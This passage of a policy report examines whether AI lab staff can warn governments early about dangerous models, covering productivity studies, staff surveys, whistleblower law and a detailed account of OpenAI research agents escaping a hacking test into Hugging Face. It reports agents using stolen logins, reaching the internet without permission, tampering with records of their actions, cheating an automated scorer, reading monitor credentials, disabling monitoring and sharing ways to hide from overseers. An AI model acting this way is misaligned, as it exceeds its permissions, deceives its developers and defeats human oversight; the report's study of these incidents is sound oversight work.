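and estimated it with a regression that took account of how hard each task was. A value of −50 percent would mean that AI halved the time. Before starting, the programmers expected −24 percent. Looking back at the end, they estimated −20 percent. The measured effect was +19 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from +2 to +39. In other words, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, and the programmers came away believing that it had taken about 80.

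Experts did worse, even though the researchers had described the study to them in detail and offered to pay for accurate answers. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39 percent, and machine learning specialists, some of whom worked at frontier labs, predicted 38 percent.

The error was probably so large because nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so people have nothing to compare the experience with. Lab staff have the same difficulty. The trial bears most directly on claims that AI is speeding up a lab's research, which require that comparison. It does not show that staff would misjudge a dangerous capability, because a person who watches a model break into a test network doesn't need to imagine what would have happened otherwise.

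The slowdown result is out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 programmers, 10 of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI (the interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The newly recruited programmers took 4 percent less time (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

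METR considered these numbers unreliable and thought the true gain was probably larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The people and tasks that benefited most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing.

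Employees' answers also depend on how an official words the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. A person can finish many more tasks with AI and still produce little more of value if nobody had thought the extra tasks worth doing before.

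METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains in value of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. It advised companies to ask managers or productivity researchers about gains across the staff instead of relying on individual engineers' accounts of their own gains.

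### What Anthropic's staff surveys found

Anthropic has used this kind of personal judgement in decisions about risk. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the company's automated tests of AI research that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out a dangerous level of ability, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

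Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different standard, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several weaknesses in this method:

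- The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 1 percent chance and one who saw a 49 percent chance ticked the same box.
- The questionnaire told staff that the company would use it to rule a risk level in or out, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged them towards low answers.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and they may have found it harder to defend a worrying answer in conversation than on a form.
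- The sample was small, and METR wanted to know more about how long the participants had used the model.

METR read only summaries of the follow-up conversations and saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But one of the five had never said that the model fell short of the threshold, and in its original review METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting that missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

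Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos Preview with 18 participants. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50 percent chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Staff said it still struggled to manage a vague task over a week, understand the organisation's priorities and verify its own work. This time the company held no follow-up conversations, though it suspected these would have lowered the numbers.

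If the one employee in 18 had contacted an official, the official would have received an honest report from a well-placed insider that AI could now do a researcher's job, and would have heard nothing from the other 17. The employee might still have been right, because someone who has worked out how to get more from a model may see an ability that colleagues have missed. But the official could not have known from the report alone how unusual that opinion was.

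In a separate survey, which METR described as a Slack poll of 130 people, technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. Their answers varied widely and averaged about fourfold. Anthropic calculated that this gain would speed up its overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also depends on having enough computing power to test ideas at scale. By its estimate, doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. An engineer could therefore truthfully tell a government that AI had quadrupled their output, and the government could greatly overestimate how much the lab's progress had sped up.

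Employees can also overestimate a new model at first. In the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and it acknowledged that it had mainly checked positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody had noticed. Even so, an official should expect a report from the first weeks of a model's use to be less accurate than one from the same employee two months later, though waiting for the later report delays the warning.

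In assessing Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave the most weight to its staff's everyday experience of the models, and said that neither seemed close to replacing researchers. It had admitted with Mythos Preview that the basis for such a judgement is hard to show to anyone else. If an employee told an official the opposite, the official would have to weigh one impression against another.

CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, provides firmer evidence than employees' impressions. Anthropic gives a model a copy of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model marks the answer against the real cause. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed recent scores in *Anthropic Risk Report*: 54.8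 percent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, and 62.8 percent for an internal system called Model 2. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. If Anthropic had kept Model 2 secret, an employee who passed on its CoBench score would have given a government a much better warning than one who said that the new model felt like a colleague.

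### Forecasts by insiders and outsiders

The METR trial makes people close to AI look too optimistic about it, but they have a better record of predicting where the technology is heading. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) were the furthest off. AI experts came closer but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

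Some of the forecasts were far too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd expected faster progress than most, yet he had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year. They reached 94 percent by September.

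These results are compatible with METR's, because a person can overrate how much today's tools help and still underrate how much better next year's will be. METR's programmers went from a measured slowdown to a probable speed-up within about a year. Todd's comparison covered leaders and experts, not ordinary lab employees, and it concerned revenue and benchmark scores more than danger. But it matters to an official who asks outside experts whether an alarming report is plausible, because experts who have underestimated the pace of progress are likely to dismiss news of it too readily.

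### Who stays, who leaves and what they still know

A lab's current staff are a selected group, because people who are seriously worried about its work have more reason to leave than people who are not. Suppose 20 people on a team of 100 are worried. If half of them leave within a year, and a tenth of the others do, 10 of the remaining 82 are worried. The proportion has fallen from 20 percent to 12 percent without anybody changing their mind. These numbers are invented, but selection had a strong effect in METR's second experiment, where the programmers who were keenest on AI stayed away and their absence made AI look less useful than it probably was.

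Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Some people join a lab's safety team because they are worried, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* show that many concerned people were still at the labs in July 2026. The overall effect probably differs by company and team. An official should be most careful with a team that has recently had several members leave over safety concerns, because agreement among those who remain is weaker evidence than it appears.

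People who leave are freer to talk, and eight of the thirteen signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter were former employees, but their knowledge goes out of date within months. Someone who left Anthropic at the end of February 2026 would have seen Mythos Preview in its first days of internal use. By the start of September, the company had released Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 and built Model 2. Claude led less than 1 percent of the lab's research when that person left, and the figure had since reached 26 percent. Buck's guess that an insider's private information is worth about 2.5 months of foresight also suggests that a former employee's knowledge soon loses its value, since much of it will become public.

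A former employee can still explain how the lab runs its tests, who can overrule the testers and whether the company has followed its own rules in the past. This can help an official ask current staff better questions, but it can't reveal the newest model's capabilities.

### Claims that staff can and cannot support

Employees are well placed to report what a model did in a test, but not necessarily to judge how dangerous it would be in the world. For example, in a biology test that Anthropic ran, Mythos 5.1 had to predict which variants of a virus's protein shell would package genetic material. It beat the score that Anthropic had set in advance as a sign of notable ability. A tester could have reported this accurately, and the report would have sounded alarming.

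Anthropic regarded the result as an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient" for designing new viruses. Its overall judgement also drew on specialists who had worked with the model. They reported that it recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas they considered new, that its plans were too optimistic, and that it sometimes misrepresented earlier findings. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one. The tester who ran the virus test could not have reached either conclusion from that result alone.

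Lab staff also lack facts that only outsiders have. The harm from a model that can break into networks depends on how quickly the networks' owners fix their software, and the harm from one that knows about weapons depends on who is trying to build them. Network operators and intelligence agencies know far more about these things than AI engineers do.

The table applies this to five claims that employees might have made about Heron.

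| Claim | Who could support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Heron broke into eight of our ten test networks" | Evaluators who read the transcripts | Whether real networks are as easy to enter |
| "Heron hid some of its actions from our monitoring" | Security staff who have the logs | Why it did so, and how often it would |
| "We left the March result out of our summary to California" | Policy staff who drafted it | Whether the law required the lab to include it |
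| "Heron has made our research five times faster" | Managers with measurements from across the company | How much of the gain came from computing power or human ideas |
| "Criminals could shut down a power grid with Heron" | Grid operators and security agencies, using the lab's test results | Whether anyone with that aim could get access to Heron |

Faster AI research is the hardest case, because the effect would appear inside the lab first and outsiders could contribute little. Employees are the obvious people to ask, but the evidence against relying on personal impressions is strongest here. Anthropic tracks the pace of its own research, but it removed many of its leading indicators from the public version of its August risk report. It also said its measures lag, so it would have difficulty detecting a very recent acceleration. An engineer may notice a speedup before it appears in those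 measures, but has no reliable way to tell it from enthusiasm about a new tool.

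## The Hugging Face breach: what staff saw, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. They exploited real flaws and used login details they found online to get out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, where they looked for ways to cheat on the test.

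The breach is a good test of whether staff see a danger first, because OpenAI has published an unusually detailed record of who noticed what. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI released on August 26. METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The evidence of what staff saw in May and June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

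| Date | Who noticed what |
|---|---|
| May 13 | An agent used someone else's Hugging Face login to look for a file. Nobody is known to have noticed. |
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop. |
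| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service. They took it offline and rebuilt it. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity tests. |
| July 8 | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board. Nobody at OpenAI noticed. |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected and contained the attack. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had attacked it, without knowing whose. |
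| July 19 | A monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in the company's own network. |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked that activity to the attack and told Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly admitted that its models were responsible. |

The May activity attracted wide attention only on September 16, when CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported outside researchers' conclusion that agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities nearly two months before the break-in. OpenAI had described some of this activity in August, but said the agents were looking for files they needed. It also said it had no evidence connecting a second burst of activity, on May 26, to the July attack.

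Staff saw warning signs well before anyone else. One team saw unauthorised internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, and the on-call staff had two weeks' warning. But Hugging Face, an outside company, was the first to recognise an attack.

### Whether OpenAI noticed before the FBI knew

In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". But four days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cited people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI had not noticed the hacking until well after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not say what they were.

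OpenAI's August report supports Reuters on the order of events. On July 19, OpenAI's security team independently found suspicious activity in the company's own network, but nothing at the time pointed to Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the logins in its own response to the attack. The July 21 statement was accurate about the activity inside OpenAI, but misleading if readers took it to mean that OpenAI had discovered the break-in. Combs reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru objected to the word "partnership", saying that Hugging Face had caught an intruder and found out that it was OpenAI.

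Accounts still disagree about when the two companies first spoke. Reuters's sources say it was on or around July 20. OpenAI says it was July 17, when it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Both may be right if the sources did not count a routine customer enquiry. In that case, OpenAI would have treated itself as a possible victim for about three days, although its own models had carried out the attack.

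### When federal officials learned

Nobody has published when the federal government learned of the attack, or when it learned that OpenAI was responsible. Hugging Face wrote that it had reported the incident to "law enforcement agencies" without naming them. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) described a report to local police, but a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch. The FBI declined to comment. Combs asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, but neither OpenAI nor the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had answered by the time his article appeared.

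July 23 is the earliest date by which a federal official definitely knew about the breach. That day, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The official did not say when the briefing took place, so it may have come before or after OpenAI's public statement.

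House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) had to ask for a briefing, which they did in a July 31 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In a follow-up letter in September, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar noted that OpenAI's reply to earlier questions had not named any law enforcement or government agency it had shared information with.

Hugging Face probably told the FBI by July 20 that an unidentified AI system had attacked it, and other officials probably learned of OpenAI's role around the time the public did. An OpenAI employee could have warned an official confidentially without leaving a public trace, but nothing published so far suggests that anyone did.

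### Not seeing, not recognising and not telling

Early warning from staff can fail because nobody sees the behaviour, because those who see it do not recognise the danger, or because those who recognise it do not tell anyone outside the company. All three happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Better whistleblower protection would mainly have helped with the third.

From July 8 to July 19, nobody at OpenAI saw what the agents were doing, so no employee could have reported it. According to Forlini, METR and Redwood Research counted 1,200 agents that used the message board, 70,000 messages between them, and 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored its internal coding agents but ran evaluations on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. People who knew OpenAI's training practices told Reuters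 that the company often ran several evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. Only a small number of staff used the research model, so few people were in a position to notice.

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of what models write as they reason, and said that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI also found that the written reasoning of Astra, its next major model, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports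 that during the July activity, agents read credentials for the monitoring tool that eventually raised the alarm. A lab therefore cannot assume that its models will never be able to access its monitoring.

Staff noticed something in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, but did not recognise how serious it was. The June decision is the easiest to understand. ExploitGym is a test in which models attack software, so when responders traced suspicious scanning to an ExploitGym run, they may have concluded that the test was working as intended. They had also discovered the message board, but according to OpenAI, its existence was "not apparent" to the leaders handling the July 5 incident, who needed to know about it.

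The responders in July treated the takeover mainly as a software problem. They closed the flaw the agents had used, rebuilt the service and, on July 6, told JFrog, which makes the software. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had solved the problem. This would have been a sensible response to an ordinary flaw, but the models were able and inclined to look for another, and they were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming.

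OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw within a day because software companies have long had a routine for reporting flaws to one another. There was no such routine for telling a government that a model had taken over part of a lab's infrastructure. OpenAI itself argued in September that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

Once OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. The clearest case of staff recognising their agents' activity without disclosing it is a separate incident on DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers. OpenAI agents began posting there in May and made more than 15,000 edits in which they shared ways to cheat on tests and hide from human monitors. Outside researchers found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. Citing two people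 familiar with the matter, Seetharaman and Satter reported on September 4 that OpenAI officials had known for weeks (*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*).

Four people also told Seetharaman and Satter that efforts inside OpenAI to widen the investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, went further, reporting that unnamed employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. Whatever the reason, people inside OpenAI knew about the incident, and the public heard of it only after outsiders had found it.

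The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when. U.S. Representatives Casar and Pat Ryan had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer. An employee who knew about the wiki could have told them, but there is no public sign that one did.

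### Whether California's law required a report

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach at any point. Nobody was hurt, so the only part of the law's incident definition that might have applied covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. There is a reasonable case for applying it, because agents tampered with records of their own actions. The law makes an exception for tests that set out to elicit deception, but it may not have covered this behaviour because ExploitGym is designed to measure hacking.

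The case against is that the deception had a narrow purpose. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, and were mainly trying to convince the automated scorer that they had obtained those answers legitimately. OpenAI could have argued that cheating on a test did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. California later judged that the breach fell below its threshold. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told Booth that under the California and New York laws "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported".

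A lower reporting threshold would not have been enough. SB 53 gives a lab 15 days from discovery, so if the June 27 alert had counted as a reportable incident, the report would have been due on July 12, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour limit, had it been in force, would have required a report by June 30, 11 days before the break-in. But the staff who saw the alert did not think it serious enough to stop the test, so they probably would not have thought to report it to a state. If the 72 hours had instead started on July 20, when OpenAI understood what had happened, the deadline would have fallen after the company's public statement.

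It is less clear whether EU law required OpenAI to report the breach. The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this duty may not cover the main model involved, because OpenAI never placed it on the market. The breach might still have fallen under the Act because GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller role in it. OpenAI's report about the German wiki suggests that the company was unwilling to rely on the narrowest reading of the law.

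### Tens of thousands of incidents

Insiders said more once the breach was public. The OpenAI employee told Booth that the breach looked like a big warning to outsiders, but that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". Models had escaped from sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) before, the employee said, and OpenAI always tried to close the gaps but could not anticipate everything a creative model might do. Three people told Reuters about notes, apparently written by an agent for later versions of itself, with instructions for escaping OpenAI's restrictions. One of them described earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. Reuters could not establish whether the notes or those tests were linked to the Hugging Face attack.

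These accounts came in the days after OpenAI's admission, too late to prevent the break-in, but they could still help officials ask questions. Casar's office used the report about disconnected monitoring for this purpose and wrote that no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied it.

The employee's remark turned out to be an understatement. On September 26, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included escaping sandboxes, setting up message boards, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitoring. Mills relied on unnamed sources, who said the total could grow much larger.

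The number is less alarming than it sounds, though still bad. Some cases came from tests in which the companies tried to make models misbehave, many of the models' attempts failed, and most are not known to have harmed anyone. Labs also run hundreds of thousands of tests, so a 5 percent misbehaviour rate across 400,000 runs would produce 20,000 incidents. In one set of tests, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs, but Anthropic had designed the tasks to be impossible to complete any other way.

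Serious and trivial cases can look the same to an insider at first. An agent that escapes because the test leaves it no other way to finish produces much the same alert as one that is about to attack another company. To use invented figures, suppose a lab has 30,000 incidents, of which 10 are serious, and its reviewers correctly flag 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flag 1 in 100 of the others. About 300 of the 309 flagged cases will not be serious. If the reviewers respond by flagging fewer, they will probably miss more of the serious ones. Reviewers face this problem whenever serious cases are rare, and it gets worse as labs run more tests.

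People also get used to frequent alarms. An engineer who has seen many harmless sandbox escapes has learned, correctly, that the next one will probably be harmless too. An official who receives a report of a sandbox escape needs to know how that escape differs from the others.

Outsiders sometimes have an easier job than staff, because they see only the public internet, where a model in a properly contained test should leave no trace. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites, and that outside researchers, not the companies, had been uncovering the full scale of the problem. Those researchers could not have found an agent that stayed inside OpenAI's network, however dangerous it was.

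By July 8, OpenAI's research agents had reached the real internet, where they could harm other people, and had found a new way out soon after OpenAI closed the old one. Those two facts set them apart from most of the other cases, and an employee who knew both would have had good reason to raise the alarm. But although a team had known about the internet access since late May, that information hadn't reached the right people, and nobody at OpenAI examined the records showing the new way out until after the break-in.

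## What keeps employees from telling a government

An employee who sees and understands a dangerous capability still has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. The tester in the Heron example faces that decision in San Francisco on March 1, 2027, when she discovers the model's hacking ability. She thinks a government should know before the lab's next summary reaches California on March 31.

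### Whether the result is reportable

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but an employee worried about an unreleased model may have no lawbreaking to report. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects an employee who reports a violation of any law to a government agency or to someone with authority inside the company. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, this is the most important older protection for frontier lab staff, and its biggest gap is that it does not cover serious dangers that break no law. Congress has passed separate whistleblower laws for industries such as aviation, railways, food and nuclear power, but not for AI.

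Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, gave an example similar to hers, though much worse than anything Heron's lab has done. A routine evaluation shows that a new model can carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to get around, then misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether even this was illegal, and doubted that an employee who told the government in confidence could do anything about being fired.

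SB 53 has since narrowed the gap by letting a "covered employee" report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the lab has broken no law. A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The tester almost certainly qualifies, because assessing such risks is her job. An engineer who found the same ability by chance while fixing a bug might not.

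It is unclear exactly which lab employees California's SB 53 protects as whistleblowers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, because the Labor Code counts some thefts of model weights as critical safety incidents. A narrow reading would cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risk. Neither reading covers contractors, although labs often hire them for red-teaming and evaluations.

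The tester must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger reaches SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. She does not have to be right, but she needs reasons to think that Heron could cause a billion-dollar loss because it broke into the lab's test networks, and she knows little about how real companies would cope with an attack. The attacks in Bullock and Arnold's example would cause far less than $1 billion in damage, so an employee would have to argue that they endangered more than 50 people.

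The tester's case also depends on what she fears. SB 53 counts only cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, so, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, it excludes attacks that a person directs, however large. She has a good case if she fears that Heron will attack a hospital network by itself, but she may have none if she fears that criminals will steal Heron and use it to attack the same hospital.

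Other staff have a route only for reporting violations of SB 53 itself, such as a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk or a missing incident report. In the Heron example, the lab might decide in July that the model's concealment did not count as an incident and let the California deadline pass. Any engineer who reasonably disagreed could then tell the state, but only 148 days or more after the tester's discovery.

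A colleague with the same result in the lab's New York office would be better protected. New York's general whistleblower law covers serious dangers to the public as well as lawbreaking, has no 50-person threshold and extends to contractors. RAISE has no whistleblower clauses, but the general law makes them largely unnecessary for this purpose.

European law would probably not help either of them. Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, this protection began in August 2026, and the EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. Someone in San Francisco could send the AI Office a message, but the protection covers only reports of breaches, and the Act probably does not apply to Heron. If the lab's Paris office had been using Heron, an employee there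 could have reported a missing risk assessment, but not the hacking ability by itself.

### The federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with three Republican and three Democratic senators. It would protect employees of AI companies who tell the government, or someone inside the company, about a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect those who report security flaws that could let a foreign country steal a model's weights. The danger would not have to meet a minimum number of casualties or dollar amount of damage. Federal employees have long had protection under a similar standard.

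The tester could therefore report Heron without estimating the damage, but she might have to wait. Bullock and Arnold describe the bill as covering a company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger, and on the day she discovers the danger, her lab has not yet had time to respond. Her claim would be stronger in April if managers had ignored her, so the bill may suit a second warning better than a first. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, read the bill more broadly, as protecting people who disclose the danger itself. A court might have to decide which reading is correct.

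In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Their version also covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. The Washington Sun (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* that Congress was still deciding what to put in the bill on December 3. An official should therefore check the final text before telling anyone that federal law protects them.

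The Great American AI Act, a much wider bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower section, which Sayidali and colleagues rated less highly. In July, House members introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to take it up in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

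The table shows how each law would treat a confidential report to a suitable official on March 1 that Heron is dangerous.

| Law | Status | Would it protect the tester? | Would it protect a contractor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Probably, if she can reasonably connect the result to a catastrophe | No |
| California's general law | In force | No, because the lab has broken no law | No |
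| New York's general law | In force | Probably, if she worked in New York | Probably, in New York |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | In force | No, because the Act probably does not apply to Heron | No, for the same reason |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as a defence bill amendment | Before Congress | Probably, at least once the lab has failed to respond | Probably, on the same terms |
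| Great American AI Act | Draft | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |

Even the most favourable of these whistleblower laws only permits an employee to speak. Ganz and Koch argued in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the moral responsibility California's law puts on employees is far greater than the legal responsibility it puts on companies.

### Whom to tell

Outside the company, SB 53 protects an employee's report of a dangerous capability only if it goes to California's Attorney General or a federal authority. It does not protect a report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the lab's own summaries and incident reports. It also does not protect a report to the UK AI Security Institute, which could probably test the employee's claim better than any of these US agencies, or to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

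The Attorney General has a whistleblower hotline, but the Institute for Law & AI found that the office has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. A tester who follows the rules could still reach an official who lacks both the expertise to understand her warning and the power to act on it. Employees who expect this are less likely to risk reporting.

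Telling the company is easier, and many employees would start there. California law requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, update them every month on what the company is doing about their concern, and summarise the reports for officers and directors every quarter. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that employers must also give all staff written notice of their rights each year. The law doesn't require an employee to go to the company first. If she does, and waits for the first update before telling the government, her warning is delayed by about a month, and the lab's summary will have reached California by then.

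These channels vary in quality, and outsiders can rarely judge them. In 2025, *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), reported that five of the six companies it looked at had not published their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI had published one, but Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found it vague about protections. The policy also sent reports through the legal team, which would have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute.

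Even when staff raise a concern properly, management can decide not to pass it on to a government. In June 2025, OpenAI staff flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that some of those staff had wanted to alert the Canadian police, but company leaders decided that the case did not meet their standard for doing so. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police until after the shooting.

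This case concerned a user rather than a model's abilities, and reporting a customer's private conversations raises privacy problems that reporting a test result does not. But it shows how employees can recognise a danger and still not tell a government. The staff took the warning sign seriously and told the people in charge. No employee is known to have gone to the police alone after the leaders said no. Someone in that position may feel that the decision is no longer theirs, especially if the managers know more about the company's rules.

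### Exit terms and equity

The best-known financial threat to lab employees came from OpenAI's exit paperwork. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign away the right to criticise the company for life, even on the basis of public facts, or lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher there, refused to sign. AIWI puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, or 85 percent of his family's net worth.

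After journalists reported on the terms, OpenAI apologised, promised not to enforce them and said it would drop them from future contracts. The "Right to Warn" letter followed within weeks. In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, that their agreements had also required them to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. That term affects early warning more directly than the ban on criticism, because the tester doesn't need to criticise anyone in public to warn a government.

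*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) noted that OpenAI said it did not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement, which is weaker than promising not to punish employees for them. The statement also did not appear to cover Congress. Other labs were free to write similar terms.

California's SB 53 now bars a frontier developer from using a contract to stop a covered employee from making a report the law protects, according to the statute's text on the legal reference site FindLaw. The tester's confidentiality agreement therefore cannot lawfully keep her from telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk, but a similar agreement may still bind an engineer the law doesn't cover. The federal bill would go further by making any waiver of its rights unenforceable.

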